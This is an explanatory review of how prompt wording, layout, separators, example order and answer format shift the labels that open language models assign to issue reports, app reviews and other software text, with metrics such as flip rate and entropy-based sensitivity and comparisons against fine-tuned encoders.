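# How prompt wording changes the labels open language models give to software text, and how they compare with fine-tuned smaller models

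## Two ways to label software text, and how a change of labels is measured

Text classification assigns each piece of text a label from a fixed list. In software engineering the texts are mostly short and informal, such as bug reports on GitHub, one-star reviews in an app store, comments on proposed code changes and sentences from requirements documents. One established method is to train a small language model on examples that people have labelled by hand. The other is to give a large general-purpose model the text along with a written instruction, called the prompt. Many of these large models, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, are open, which means anyone can download their weights and run them. Prompting needs no training data, but two people who word the same instruction differently may get different labels for the same text.

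### What projects label, and why

An issue report has a short title and a longer body in which a user reports a defect, asks for an enhancement or raises some other concern (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, *LabelMate*, 2026). Labels help maintainers decide what to fix first and who should handle it. GitHub supplies nine by default, including Bug, Enhancement, Question and Documentation (*Classifying Issues in Open-source GitHub Repositories*, 2025). Large projects use many more, with a median of 124 across the 30 popular repositories that Johnston and colleagues collected. They also cite two surveys, each of more than ten million issue reports, in which only 46% and 55% of reports had a label. Most automatic labelling has used broader categories, at first separating bugs from everything else and later sorting reports into bug, feature and question (*Applying Large Language Models to Issue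 Classification*, 2025).

App reviews carry similar information in looser language. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) imagine the team behind a messaging app after a new release. "Messages fail to send" is a bug report, and "add message scheduling" is a feature request. A complaint that the app opens too slowly concerns a non-functional requirement, which describes how well the software does its job rather than what it does. The same distinction applies to requirements documents. Sorting reviews this way lets a company send each one to the team that can act on it, which is the use considered in *Exploring Zero-Shot App Review Classification with ChatGPT* (2025).

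Labels for developer comments often describe sentiment as negative, neutral or positive. *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Irsan and colleagues, 2023) gives one practical use: finding sentences that complain about a programming interface. Researchers also count these labels to study how developers behave, so the choice of labelling tool can affect their findings. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier replication study in which off-the-shelf sentiment tools gave conflicting results.

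### Training an encoder

An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa is trained on a large body of text, mainly by predicting masked words. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the words around it, and it does not write answers. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a classification layer, which takes the vector for the whole text and computes one number per permitted label. The softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier picks the most probable label. Fine-tuning then runs labelled examples through the whole network and adjusts the weights to make the right label more probable. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 80% of each dataset for five passes, kept the version that scored best on another 10%, and used the last 10% for testing.

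Since the layer has exactly one output per label, every text receives a permitted label and there is no prompt wording to vary. However, fine-tuning requires labelled data, and the layer may still never output some of the labels. For example, one dataset of Google Play reviews has 341 labelled items, only 25 of them neutral, and encoders that an earlier study fine-tuned on it labelled no test reviews neutral.

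### Prompting an instruction-tuned model

An instruction-tuned model is a text generator trained further to follow written instructions. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and adds one token to the text. A zero-shot prompt only states the task, while a few-shot prompt also gives worked examples, such as "Add dark mode" labeled Feature Request. The output is text or token probabilities, so researchers have to decide how to turn it into a label.

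*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) uses both common methods of getting a label from a language model. The first compares only the probabilities of the label tokens immediately after the prompt and picks the highest. This always yields a label, even a nearly meaningless one. If "bug" has a probability of 0.0002 and "question" 0.0001, the item is labelled a bug, although almost all of the probability is on other words. The second method lets the model write a reply and searches it for the label names. If exactly one occurs, that is the label; otherwise, the item has no label.

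These methods can give different results for the same model and the same questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that an instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 30.2 by first-token probability and 50.8 by written answer. Mistral 7B scored 53.2 and 53.6. These models are old, but Gemma's gap of about 20 points suggests that when a comparison changes both the prompt and the method of reading the answer, the method may account for some of the difference.

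Written replies need further rules because some are invalid. Zhang and colleagues recorded replies such as "mixed" as neutral. In their Jira dataset, which has no neutral class, they counted neutral replies as errors. Listing the permitted labels in the prompt does much to keep replies usable. When Johnston and colleagues left the list out, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 8,020 different labels for 13,210 issue reports, and 61.77% of those labels occurred only once.

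### What can change in a prompt

A prompt has more parts than its author may notice. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, built theirs from seven, with separate places for the category definition, the classification rules and the wording of the labels. Any part can change in a way that leaves the labelling rule alone, or in a way that adds to the rule or takes something from it. For a prompt that sorts issue reports, the difference looks like this:

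| Part of the prompt | Change that keeps the rule | Change that alters the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task wording | "Classify this issue" becomes "Choose a category for this issue" | A new sentence: crashes from wrong user settings are not bugs |
| Label names and order | "question, bug" in place of "bug, question" | "bug" becomes "security bug" |
| Layout | A line break replaces a colon | Normally none |
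| Examples | The same examples in another order | More examples, or one that settles a borderline case |
| Output format | "Label only" becomes "One label and nothing else" | "Unclear" becomes a permitted answer |

Only the changes in the middle column test prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, which is whether labels change when the task and the text stay the same. Layout changes belong there almost by definition, and they can change scores on their own. The effect of rewording varies considerably by kind. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several kinds separately on a prompt about investors. Turning verbs into nouns shifted the annotations by 16.5 percentage points from the original, while using synonyms shifted them by 3.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

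*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a change from the right-hand column. It uses TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. The ten questions on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct's labels varied most were all about dates, and the prompt didn't say which class dates belonged to. The researchers added one sentence assigning them to the class Number. Across 30 rephrasings of each of the ten questions, correct labels rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording was therefore due to a missing rule, though the size of the gain is not typical because the researchers had picked the ten worst cases.

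Replacing a label's name with a near-synonym may change the rule the model applies, even if the written definition stays the same. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the written definitions among the labels, so that "rally", for example, was paired with the definition of another kind of protest. On news reports of protests, Mistral 7B followed the swapped definitions in 10.75% of cases and the names' original meanings in 55.8%. The model had evidently learned its own definitions of the names in training.

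### Scores against the correct labels

All the usual scores start from counts. For the label "bug", a true positive (TP) is a bug that the classifier labels as a bug, a false positive (FP) is something else that it labels as a bug, and a false negative (FN) is a bug that it misses. Then

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F1=\frac{2\times\text{Precision}\times\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}$$

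Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all *C* classes. Micro-F1 first adds up the counts over all classes:

$$\text{Macro-F1}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}F1_c,\qquad \text{Micro-F1}=\frac{2\sum_c TP_c}{2\sum_c TP_c+\sum_c FP_c+\sum_c FN_c}$$

Micro-F1 and macro-F1 can differ widely. The Stack Overflow dataset that Zhang and colleagues used has 1,191 neutral sentences out of 1,500. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would have a micro-F1 of 0.79, but its macro-F1 would be 0.30 because it would score zero on the two rare classes.

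When every item gets exactly one valid label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of correct labels, because each mistake adds one false positive (for the label given) and one false negative (for the label missed). The two measures differ when some answers are invalid. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 issues correctly and 10 wrongly, and gives no usable answer for the last 10. Accuracy is 0.80, but there are 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, so micro-F1 is 0.84.

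Performance spread is the difference between the best and the worst score *s* over a set of prompts, for one model on one dataset:

$$\text{Spread}=\max_i s_i-\min_i s_i$$

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts for TREC that differed in phrasing but kept the same labels and formatting. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.392 to 0.756, a spread of 0.364. Adding prompts to a set can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged, so a spread from 20 prompts is not comparable with one from three.

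### Counting the labels that change

None of these scores records which items a classifier gets right. The label flip rate does not look at correctness at all. For prompts *p* and *q* and *N* texts, it is

$$\text{Flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,p(x_k)\neq q(x_k)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels for text *k* differ and 0 if they agree. Liu's pairwise agreement rate for unranked labels is one minus this number.

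Take 100 issues and two prompts, each of which yields 80 correct labels. If the 20 errors of the first prompt fall on different issues from the 20 errors of the second, the prompts disagree on 40 issues. More generally, disagreement depends on how many issues both prompts get wrong:

| Issues that both prompts get wrong | Issues with different labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 to 30 |
| 20 | 0 to 20 |

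The ranges arise because, with three or more classes, two wrong labels can differ from each other. Suppose instead that there are only two classes, with 50 bugs and 50 other issues. With the first prompt, the model labels every bug correctly but also labels 20 of the other issues as bugs. With the second, it labels none of the other issues as bugs but misses 20 bugs. Both prompts have an accuracy of 0.80 and a macro-F1 of 0.79, but the first produces 70 bug labels and the second 30. A maintainer planning the month's work or a researcher counting bugs would reach quite different conclusions depending on the prompt.

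A model's accuracy can stay nearly constant while many of its answers change. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt structure on multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, the accuracy of the open model GPT-NeoX-20B stayed near 29% (±0.43 points), but its answer changed at least once on 52% of the questions. They call this second figure ambiguity. It counts a question if any two prompts in the set disagree on it, so it grows with the number of prompts and is higher than a flip rate between two prompts. Because accuracy was low, many answers could also change from one wrong option to another without affecting it. In industry such changes are called churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that they can disrupt systems built on the earlier predictions without improving accuracy.

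A flip rate alone does not measure whether the labels got worse. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) added false health claims to prompts, which changed the prompts' meaning. About 19.5% of the labels flipped for both Qwen2.5-7B and the commercial model GPT-4.1-nano, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 points for GPT-4.1-nano.

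Some labels flip even when the prompt stays the same. In five runs of unchanged prompts on a task of scoring answers, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found an overlap of 89.8%, and attributes the instability to floating-point arithmetic. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86. For the two prompts with 70 and 30 bugs, it would be 0.31. A flip rate of a few per cent means little until researchers rerun the same prompt and subtract the flips that occur without any change in wording.

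With many prompts, a single number per text is handier than a long list of pairs. Errica and colleagues write *p(y|x)* for the average probability of label *y* for text *x* over all rephrasings of a prompt. If each rephrasing yields one fixed label, this is simply the share of rephrasings that yield *y*. Sensitivity is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}p(y|x)\ln p(y|x)$$

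With three labels and 30 rephrasings, an issue labelled a bug all 30 times has a sensitivity of 0. An even split between two labels gives 0.63, and an even split among all three gives 1. Computing sensitivity doesn't require correct labels, so a project can do it on its own unlabelled issues and have people read the most sensitive ones.

Consistency does need correct labels. It compares two texts *x* and *x′* of the same true class:

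$$\text{Consistency}(x,x')=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\left|p(y|x)-p(y|x')\right|$$

If a model labels one bug report "bug" under every rephrasing of the prompt, and labels another "bug" under half of them and "question" under the rest, their consistency is 0.5. When consistency is low, rewording affects members of the same class differently, so a single change to the prompt is unlikely to help them all.

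On TREC, with 30 rephrasings of a simple prompt, average sensitivity was 0.127 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.223 for Mixtral-8x7B. On CommitmentBank, a three-class language task, the figures were 0.018 and 0.203, so one model can be steady on a task where another is not. Sensitivity and consistency should be reported with a score for how correct the labels are, because a classifier that gives every text the same label gets a perfect result on both. Both measures also depend on who or what rephrases the prompt. Here, language models did the rephrasing and reworded only the task description.

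Careful people would also disagree about how to label some texts. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students and 13 models label the same political texts from the same instructions, and the models disagreed with one another most on the texts the students disagreed on. When an issue report is half complaint and half question, a changed label may reflect the report, or the rule for sorting it, more than the prompt.

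## Layout, separators and example order: tests on general text

Changing a prompt's layout, the character that separates its worked examples or the order of those examples does not change the labelling rule. If the labels change after such an edit, the cause is the model or the way researchers read its answers. Most experiments on these edits used film reviews, news and exam questions rather than software text, and the earliest used models that are now several generations old.

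### Searching among equivalent layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread, a tool that looks for the best and worst layout of a prompt. It starts from a small grammar in which each field has a descriptor such as "Issue", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar lists the possible separators, the ways to capitalise a descriptor, the characters that can stand between two fields, and the ways to number a list of options. For example, "Issue:" and "Label:" on separate lines could become "ISSUE -" and "LABEL -" on one line. Two layouts are equivalent only if they have the same structure and descriptors, so "Issue" never becomes "Report". If the options change from A and B to I and II, the tool also changes any mention of them in the instruction.

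Even this grammar yields too many layouts to test each one on a whole dataset. FormatSpread draws a random sample of them and spends its tests where they are most informative, using a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each layout, it keeps a probability distribution over that layout's true accuracy.
2. It draws one number from every distribution and picks the layout with the highest draw.
3. It tests that layout on a small batch of new texts and updates the distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.
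4. After half the budget, it starts looking for the lowest accuracy instead, keeping what it has learned.

With 320 layouts and 51,200 test answers, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the tests evenly among the layouts came within 4 points.

The experiments covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task and number of examples, only the layout varied, while the examples and their order stayed fixed. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points. The paper's headline figure of 76 points is the most extreme case for one model, LLaMA-2-13B, in prompts with worked examples. Sclar and colleagues don't name the task or the number of examples behind that figure, though their main experiments used one or five. They report a larger spread, 87.6 points, for LLaMA-2-70B on one task with 320 layouts and one example. The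 median over all tasks in that setup was 17.1 points, which is higher partly because more layouts were tested.

One task was to sort passages by whether they contain a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so with the colons the model must have systematically favoured wrong answers. These scores come from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. When the researchers checked the written answer instead, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%), for what appears to be the same pair of layouts.

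Written answers were generally more sensitive, with median spreads of 12 to 28 points depending on the model, partly because some layouts led models to write something other than a permitted answer. For the two Falcon models, the share of valid answers was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.93 to 0.96).

No layout was good for every model. A layout that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Improving a layout step by step doesn't work well either. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three layouts, each one small edit away from the last. Accuracy moved steadily in one direction in about a third of the chains, which is what random order would produce.

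For someone who needs just one working prompt, the typical variation matters more than the extremes. Across 500 layouts tested with LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 4 points on the median task. An ordinary layout will usually lower accuracy by a few points, but a developer can't tell by looking at a layout whether it is one of the bad ones.

### The character between two examples

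Newer models are also sensitive to the character that separates the worked examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only this character, testing 30 options, including commas, hashes and a line break, on four open instruction-tuned models. The benchmarks were MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. For three of the models, they also tested prompts with an added line naming the separator. The table gives the spread in accuracy points over the 30 characters, first without that line and then with it.

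| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

A single separator can account for most of the spread in a model's scores. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2-9B scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the separators and 65.0% with a question mark. Leaving out the question mark would reduce its spread from 16.4 points to 2.4. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, scored well below its best with most separators. It reached about 51% with an exclamation mark or a line break, and between 22% and 37% with every other character. A researcher who tested only commas would conclude that the model does little better than guessing, which would give 20% on these five-option questions.

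Su and colleagues write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU scores support this only if different models may use different separators. When the three smaller models use the same separator, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the characters, Gemma-2-9B with five and Llama-3.1-8B with none. Even then, this trivial choice can change which model leads. Qwen leads Gemma by 65.0% to 60.2% with an exclamation mark but trails it by 41.5% to 49.2% with a hash.

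Naming the separator raised average accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by up to 27.9 points, but narrowed the spread in only five of the nine cases. The largest average gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, where the spread widened because accuracy rose from 25% to 74% with a percent sign but only from 24% to 28% with an underscore. Su and colleagues also recommend a line break or an exclamation mark as generally good separators. Both are reasonable defaults, but on MMLU the line break scored 12.6 points below the exclamation mark for Qwen2.5-7B.

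They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on chat data, once in the ordinary way and once with random characters in place of a line break in the chat template. The random characters brought no consistent benefit. After either kind of training, the spread was below 2.3 points on all three benchmarks. They give no scores for the model before training, so its spread may already have been small.

The separator also matters in classification tasks. On Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank, Llama-3.1-8B scored from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. The researchers had replaced the label names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn their meaning only from the examples. Unclear boundaries between examples are probably most harmful in that situation. A further test fits this explanation: when Llama-3.1-8B had to look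 up an entry in a list, its attention scores for the right entry were 25% higher with a line break than with a space.

### Which examples, and in what order

Using worked examples also means choosing which ones to include and how to order them. Two studies showed that order alone could determine whether a prompt worked. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took four examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and tried all 24 orders on models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, which is chance. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that swapping the only two examples in a prompt lowered the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 88.5% to 51.3%.

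As with layouts, a good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Adding examples raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders. Very long prompts may be an exception. Su and colleagues cite Bertsch and colleagues (2024), who found that order mattered much less with hundreds of examples. *Order Matters* (2025), which separates the effect of choosing examples from the effect of ordering them, still reports that it is difficult to identify orders that work well everywhere.

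With most of the failing orders, the model gave far too many texts the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick an order without any labelled data. They had the model generate texts and label them using each candidate order, then computed the entropy of the label shares for each order. The formula is the one for sensitivity without the scaling, except that each share is a share of the texts instead of the rephrasings of a prompt.

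Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 issues as bugs and 5 as questions with one example order, but splits them 55 to 45 with another. The method picks the second order because its labels have higher entropy (0.69 versus 0.20). On SST-2, choosing orders this way raised the average accuracy of the largest GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, while choosing them using the true labels gave 86.1%. The method favors an even split, which suits a balanced dataset like SST-2, but it would pick the wrong order in a project where 95% of the issues really are bugs.

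### Three biases behind the one-sided answers

Zhao and colleagues traced the one-sided answers to three biases. One of them, majority-label bias, is a tendency to repeat the label most common among the examples. With three bug reports and one question in the prompt, a model with this bias would label too many issues as bugs. The bias can make one example worse than none. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries on 14 topics, adding a single example lowered the mean accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 36.0% to 25.9%. The researchers attribute such drops to the model often repeating the one label in the prompt.

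Much of the effect of example order comes from recency bias, the model's tendency to favour the labels nearest the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive example reviews followed by a negative one, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive.

Common-token bias comes from the text the model was originally trained on. The model chooses a label by producing its name, and it produces frequent words more readily than rare ones. On DBPedia, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the dataset has equal numbers of both. Renaming "enhancement" to "feature" could therefore change how often a model picks that label, even if maintainers use both names to mean the same thing.

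Together, these biases often simply shift the probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for almost everything, so labelling every review above 0.50 as positive produced many errors. The model could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, since raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have made 94% of the labels correct.

### Calibration with a content-free input

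A shift like that can be measured and removed. Suppose the probability that a model gives to label *y* for text *x* combines the support that the text gives the label, *q*, with a bias *b* that depends only on the prompt and the label:

$$p(y|x)\propto q(y|x)\,b(y)$$

Now put "N/A" where the text should be. This input has no content, so it should support each of the *C* labels equally, and *q* is 1/*C* for all of them. Whatever differences remain in the model's probabilities for this content-free input, written *p*<sub>cf</sub>, must come from the bias. Dividing by them cancels it:

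$$q(y|x)=\frac{p(y|x)/p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'|x)/p_{\text{cf}}(y')}$$

The calibrated label is the one with the highest *q*. In one of Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompts, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% Positive, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. Take two invented reviews that the model rates as 58% and 70% Positive:

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, before | 0.58 | 0.70 |
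| Positive, divided by 0.618 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Negative, before | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Negative, divided by 0.382 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| Positive, rescaled so that both labels sum to 1 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Label before and after | Positive → Negative | Positive → Positive |

With two labels, the procedure is the same as moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.618. It needs no labelled data and only a few extra queries per prompt.

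Calibration sometimes raised accuracy substantially. With four examples, it raised the mean accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%, and that of the 2.7-billion-parameter version on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports a smaller improvement on the open model BLOOM with four examples, from an average of 71.7 to 75.9. Most of that improvement came from one dataset, where the score rose from 29.1 to 64.8, while the score on another fell from 72.2 to 70.4.

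Calibration moves the cut-off between labels, which cannot help if the prompt has also mixed up which texts look more positive than others. That may be why Lu and colleagues still found large differences between example orders after calibrating. The choice of content-free input is also arbitrary. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with one example, accuracy on SST-2 was 69.1% with "the" and 79.4% with "the man.", so they averaged over three inputs. Calibration can also remove a useful bias, such as a lean towards "neutral" when four out of five developer comments are neutral. It also needs label probabilities, so a developer who sees only written replies has to try something else, such as fuller instructions.

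### The format of the answer

Written replies bring in another choice that has nothing to do with the labelling rule, namely the form in which the model should state its label. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared three forms with Mistral-7B-v0.3. They fine-tuned the model to write the right answer after a prompt, so unlike the models in the earlier tests, this one had seen labelled examples of its task during training. One dataset had five classes of patents with one label each. In the other, a patent could have several of 14 labels. The scores are micro-F1:

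| Answer format | One label per patent | Several labels per patent |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 0.753 | 0.262 |
| Full label names | 0.785 | 0.277 |
| JSON list | 0.850 | 0.838 |

JSON is a standard notation for structured data that puts brackets around a list and quotation marks around each item. The large gap in the last column comes mainly from how Yousefiramandi and Cooney's program read the answers. With letters or names, the model often wrote only one label, or a list with commas that did not fit the pattern the program required. They marked a reply wrong whenever the program could not read it. A more lenient program might have accepted some of those answers, so 0.262 is a poor measure of how well the model understood the patents.

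The first column is closer to the usual situation in software projects, where each issue gets one label. In that column, the format changed the score by about 10 points. Each score comes from a single training run and 400 test patents, and the choice of patents alone gives a standard error of roughly 2 points. Given that error, the gap between letters and full names is too small to mean much. The advantage of JSON is more convincing, although another training run could change its size.

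### Do larger or instruction-tuned models vary less?

Increasing model size raises average accuracy more reliably than it reduces sensitivity. In the separator tests, Llama-3.1-70B had a smaller spread than Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but a larger one on CommonsenseQA (40.0 points against 29.1). Both Llama models date from 2024, and later open models may behave differently. The commercial model GPT-4o had a spread of 45.6 points on MMLU in the same study. However, its score fell below 65% with only three of the 30 characters, and the researchers had to extract its answers from written replies, so unreadable replies may explain part of the drop.

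Instruction tuning did not remove the problem either. All the open models in the separator table are instruction-tuned. Sclar and colleagues compared Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version and found substantial spreads in both. A layout that beat another on the original model also beat it on the tuned model only 61% of the time. A team that chooses a prompt for one version of a model therefore needs to test it again on the next.

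Accuracy can vary little across example orders because a model is close to guessing. On SST-2, the standard deviation that Lu and colleagues report fell from 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 0.6 for the 175-billion version, a clear benefit of size. On Subj, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, it rose from 2.9 to 7.3. The smaller model's average accuracy on Subj was 49.1%, about the same as guessing, so a bad order could not lower it much.

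## Do clear instructions remove the sensitivity?

Many early experiments used prompts that barely stated the task. One such prompt follows a film review with "My feedback to the film is" and leaves the model to finish the sentence, which it could do with "positive", "mixed" or "that it drags". A prompt is underspecified if it does not state the task or the permitted labels. Pecher and colleagues argue that underspecified prompts cause a large part of the sensitivity reported in the literature. They count the calibration tests and FormatSpread among the studies that used such prompts, although FormatSpread's prompts did contain an instruction. Other researchers attribute the sensitivity to the way answers are scored. If either explanation is right, a maintainer who writes a clear prompt and reads the replies properly should see less variation than the largest reported spreads.

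### Ten minimal prompts against ten instructions

Pecher and colleagues collected ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each of three datasets: SST-2, MMLU and AG News, in which news items are sorted into four topics. Each instruction prompt states the task and limits the answer, for example with "Choose one of the following: negative; positive." They took most of the prompts from earlier studies and had GPT-4o write the rest. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B, each before and after instruction tuning. They scored each combination twice, once using the label probabilities and once using the written reply.

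The table shows the mean accuracy of two of the base models over ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets. The two approximate figures are calculated from the paper's averages for subsets of the prompts.

| Base model and dataset | Scored by | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | Probability | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Probability | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
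| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | Probability | about 72 | 62.9 (5.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SST-2 | Probability | 82.6 (5.1) | 77.6 (11.9) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG News | Probability | about 66 | 42.9 (7.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | Written reply | 4.1 (3.6) | 72.7 (21.3) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SST-2 | Written reply | 1.2 (1.6) | 64.3 (10.4) |

The MMLU result is the best evidence for the argument, since instructions raised accuracy by 13 points and nearly eliminated the variation. Most of the original variation came from a few prompts that failed. The subset averages imply that three of the ten minimal prompts averaged 22.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the other seven averaged 52.7%. Three of the ten end with the question and its options, with no words leading into an answer, and these may well be the three that failed.

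Other results go against the argument. Instructions lowered accuracy on AG News for all the base models, and on SST-2 for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B. With Llama-3.2-3B, seven of the SST-2 instruction prompts averaged 84.3% accuracy and the other three averaged 62.0%. All ten state the task and both labels, and a reader could not easily pick out the three that did worse.

Pecher and colleagues suggest that the dataset or the models may explain the AG News results. But the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached 89.2% on the dataset with minimal prompts and a few worked examples, so the dataset is not too hard. The instructions may have lacked something that the examples supplied, possibly the meaning of the label "technology". The prompts used that label for a class that covers both science and technology, so a model given only the label's name could easily put an item about a fossil in another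 class.

For written replies on SST-2, instructions raised Llama-3.1-8B's standard deviation from 3.6 to 21.3 points, mainly because the minimal prompts had almost always failed to produce a label. The base model often continued describing the film instead.

### When the label probabilities are tiny

With the minimal SST-2 prompts, the base Llama-3.1-8B gave "positive" an average probability of 0.019 and "negative" 0.006, leaving more than 97% for other words. With instructions, the averages rose to 0.298 and 0.228.

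Small probabilities are not harmful in themselves, because only their ratio decides the label. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 lead to the same choice as 0.6 and 0.3. Using the notation from the calibration formula, where *q* is the support from the text and *b* the bias from the prompt, the ratio splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{positive}|x)}{p(\text{negative}|x)}=\ln\frac{q(\text{positive}|x)}{q(\text{negative}|x)}+\ln\frac{b(\text{positive})}{b(\text{negative})}$$

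The first term on the right depends on the review, and the second depends only on the prompt. If neither label is a natural next word, the review may have little effect on which is more likely, so the first term is close to zero. Grammar and word frequency then largely decide the label, and a small rewording that changes the second term can flip many labels. To the extent that the label does not depend on the review, it is no better than a random one.

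Pecher and colleagues describe decisions based on such small probabilities as more or less random. That fits the three failed MMLU prompts, for which each answer letter had an average probability of only 0.024%. But under minimal prompts on AG News, the four labels together received about 0.06% of the probability. Accuracy was still about 72%, against 25% for guessing, so the text was evidently still affecting the labels' relative probabilities.

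A low label probability therefore suggests a bad prompt but doesn't prove it. In every reported comparison, prompts with above-average label probabilities were more accurate on average than the rest. Across prompts, the correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.757 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.532 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.337 for Llama-2-13B. A project can compute label probabilities on its own unlabelled issues, so they are an easy first check on a new prompt.

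Some of the low probabilities may come from the space at the end of the prompt. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, store a word together with the space before it. Nearly all the prompts in this study already end in a space, so the usual token for "positive", which includes its own space, no longer fits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that studies of multiple-choice questions differ in how they tokenize the space before the answer letter, and that some treat it as a separate token. Since both minimal and instruction prompts end in a space, it can't explain the whole difference between them, but it could make probability scoring less reliable for both.

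### Evidence from inside the model

An underspecified prompt might prevent a model from working out the answer, or only from expressing it. To find out which, Pecher and colleagues recorded the vectors at each of the model's layers. A language model passes these vectors from layer to layer, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities of the next token. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and measured its accuracy on new texts.

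Probes on the middle layers were accurate with both kinds of prompts, and only slightly less accurate than with worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell to about chance in the last layers. Llama-2-13B was an exception, as its accuracy dropped earlier and was around chance on MMLU. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can generally solve the task internally but have trouble turning the result into words.

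The results from the middle layers support a weaker conclusion, that the vectors contain enough information for a trained classifier (a probe) to recover the label. This is also true of the vectors from an encoder such as RoBERTa before fine-tuning. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information.

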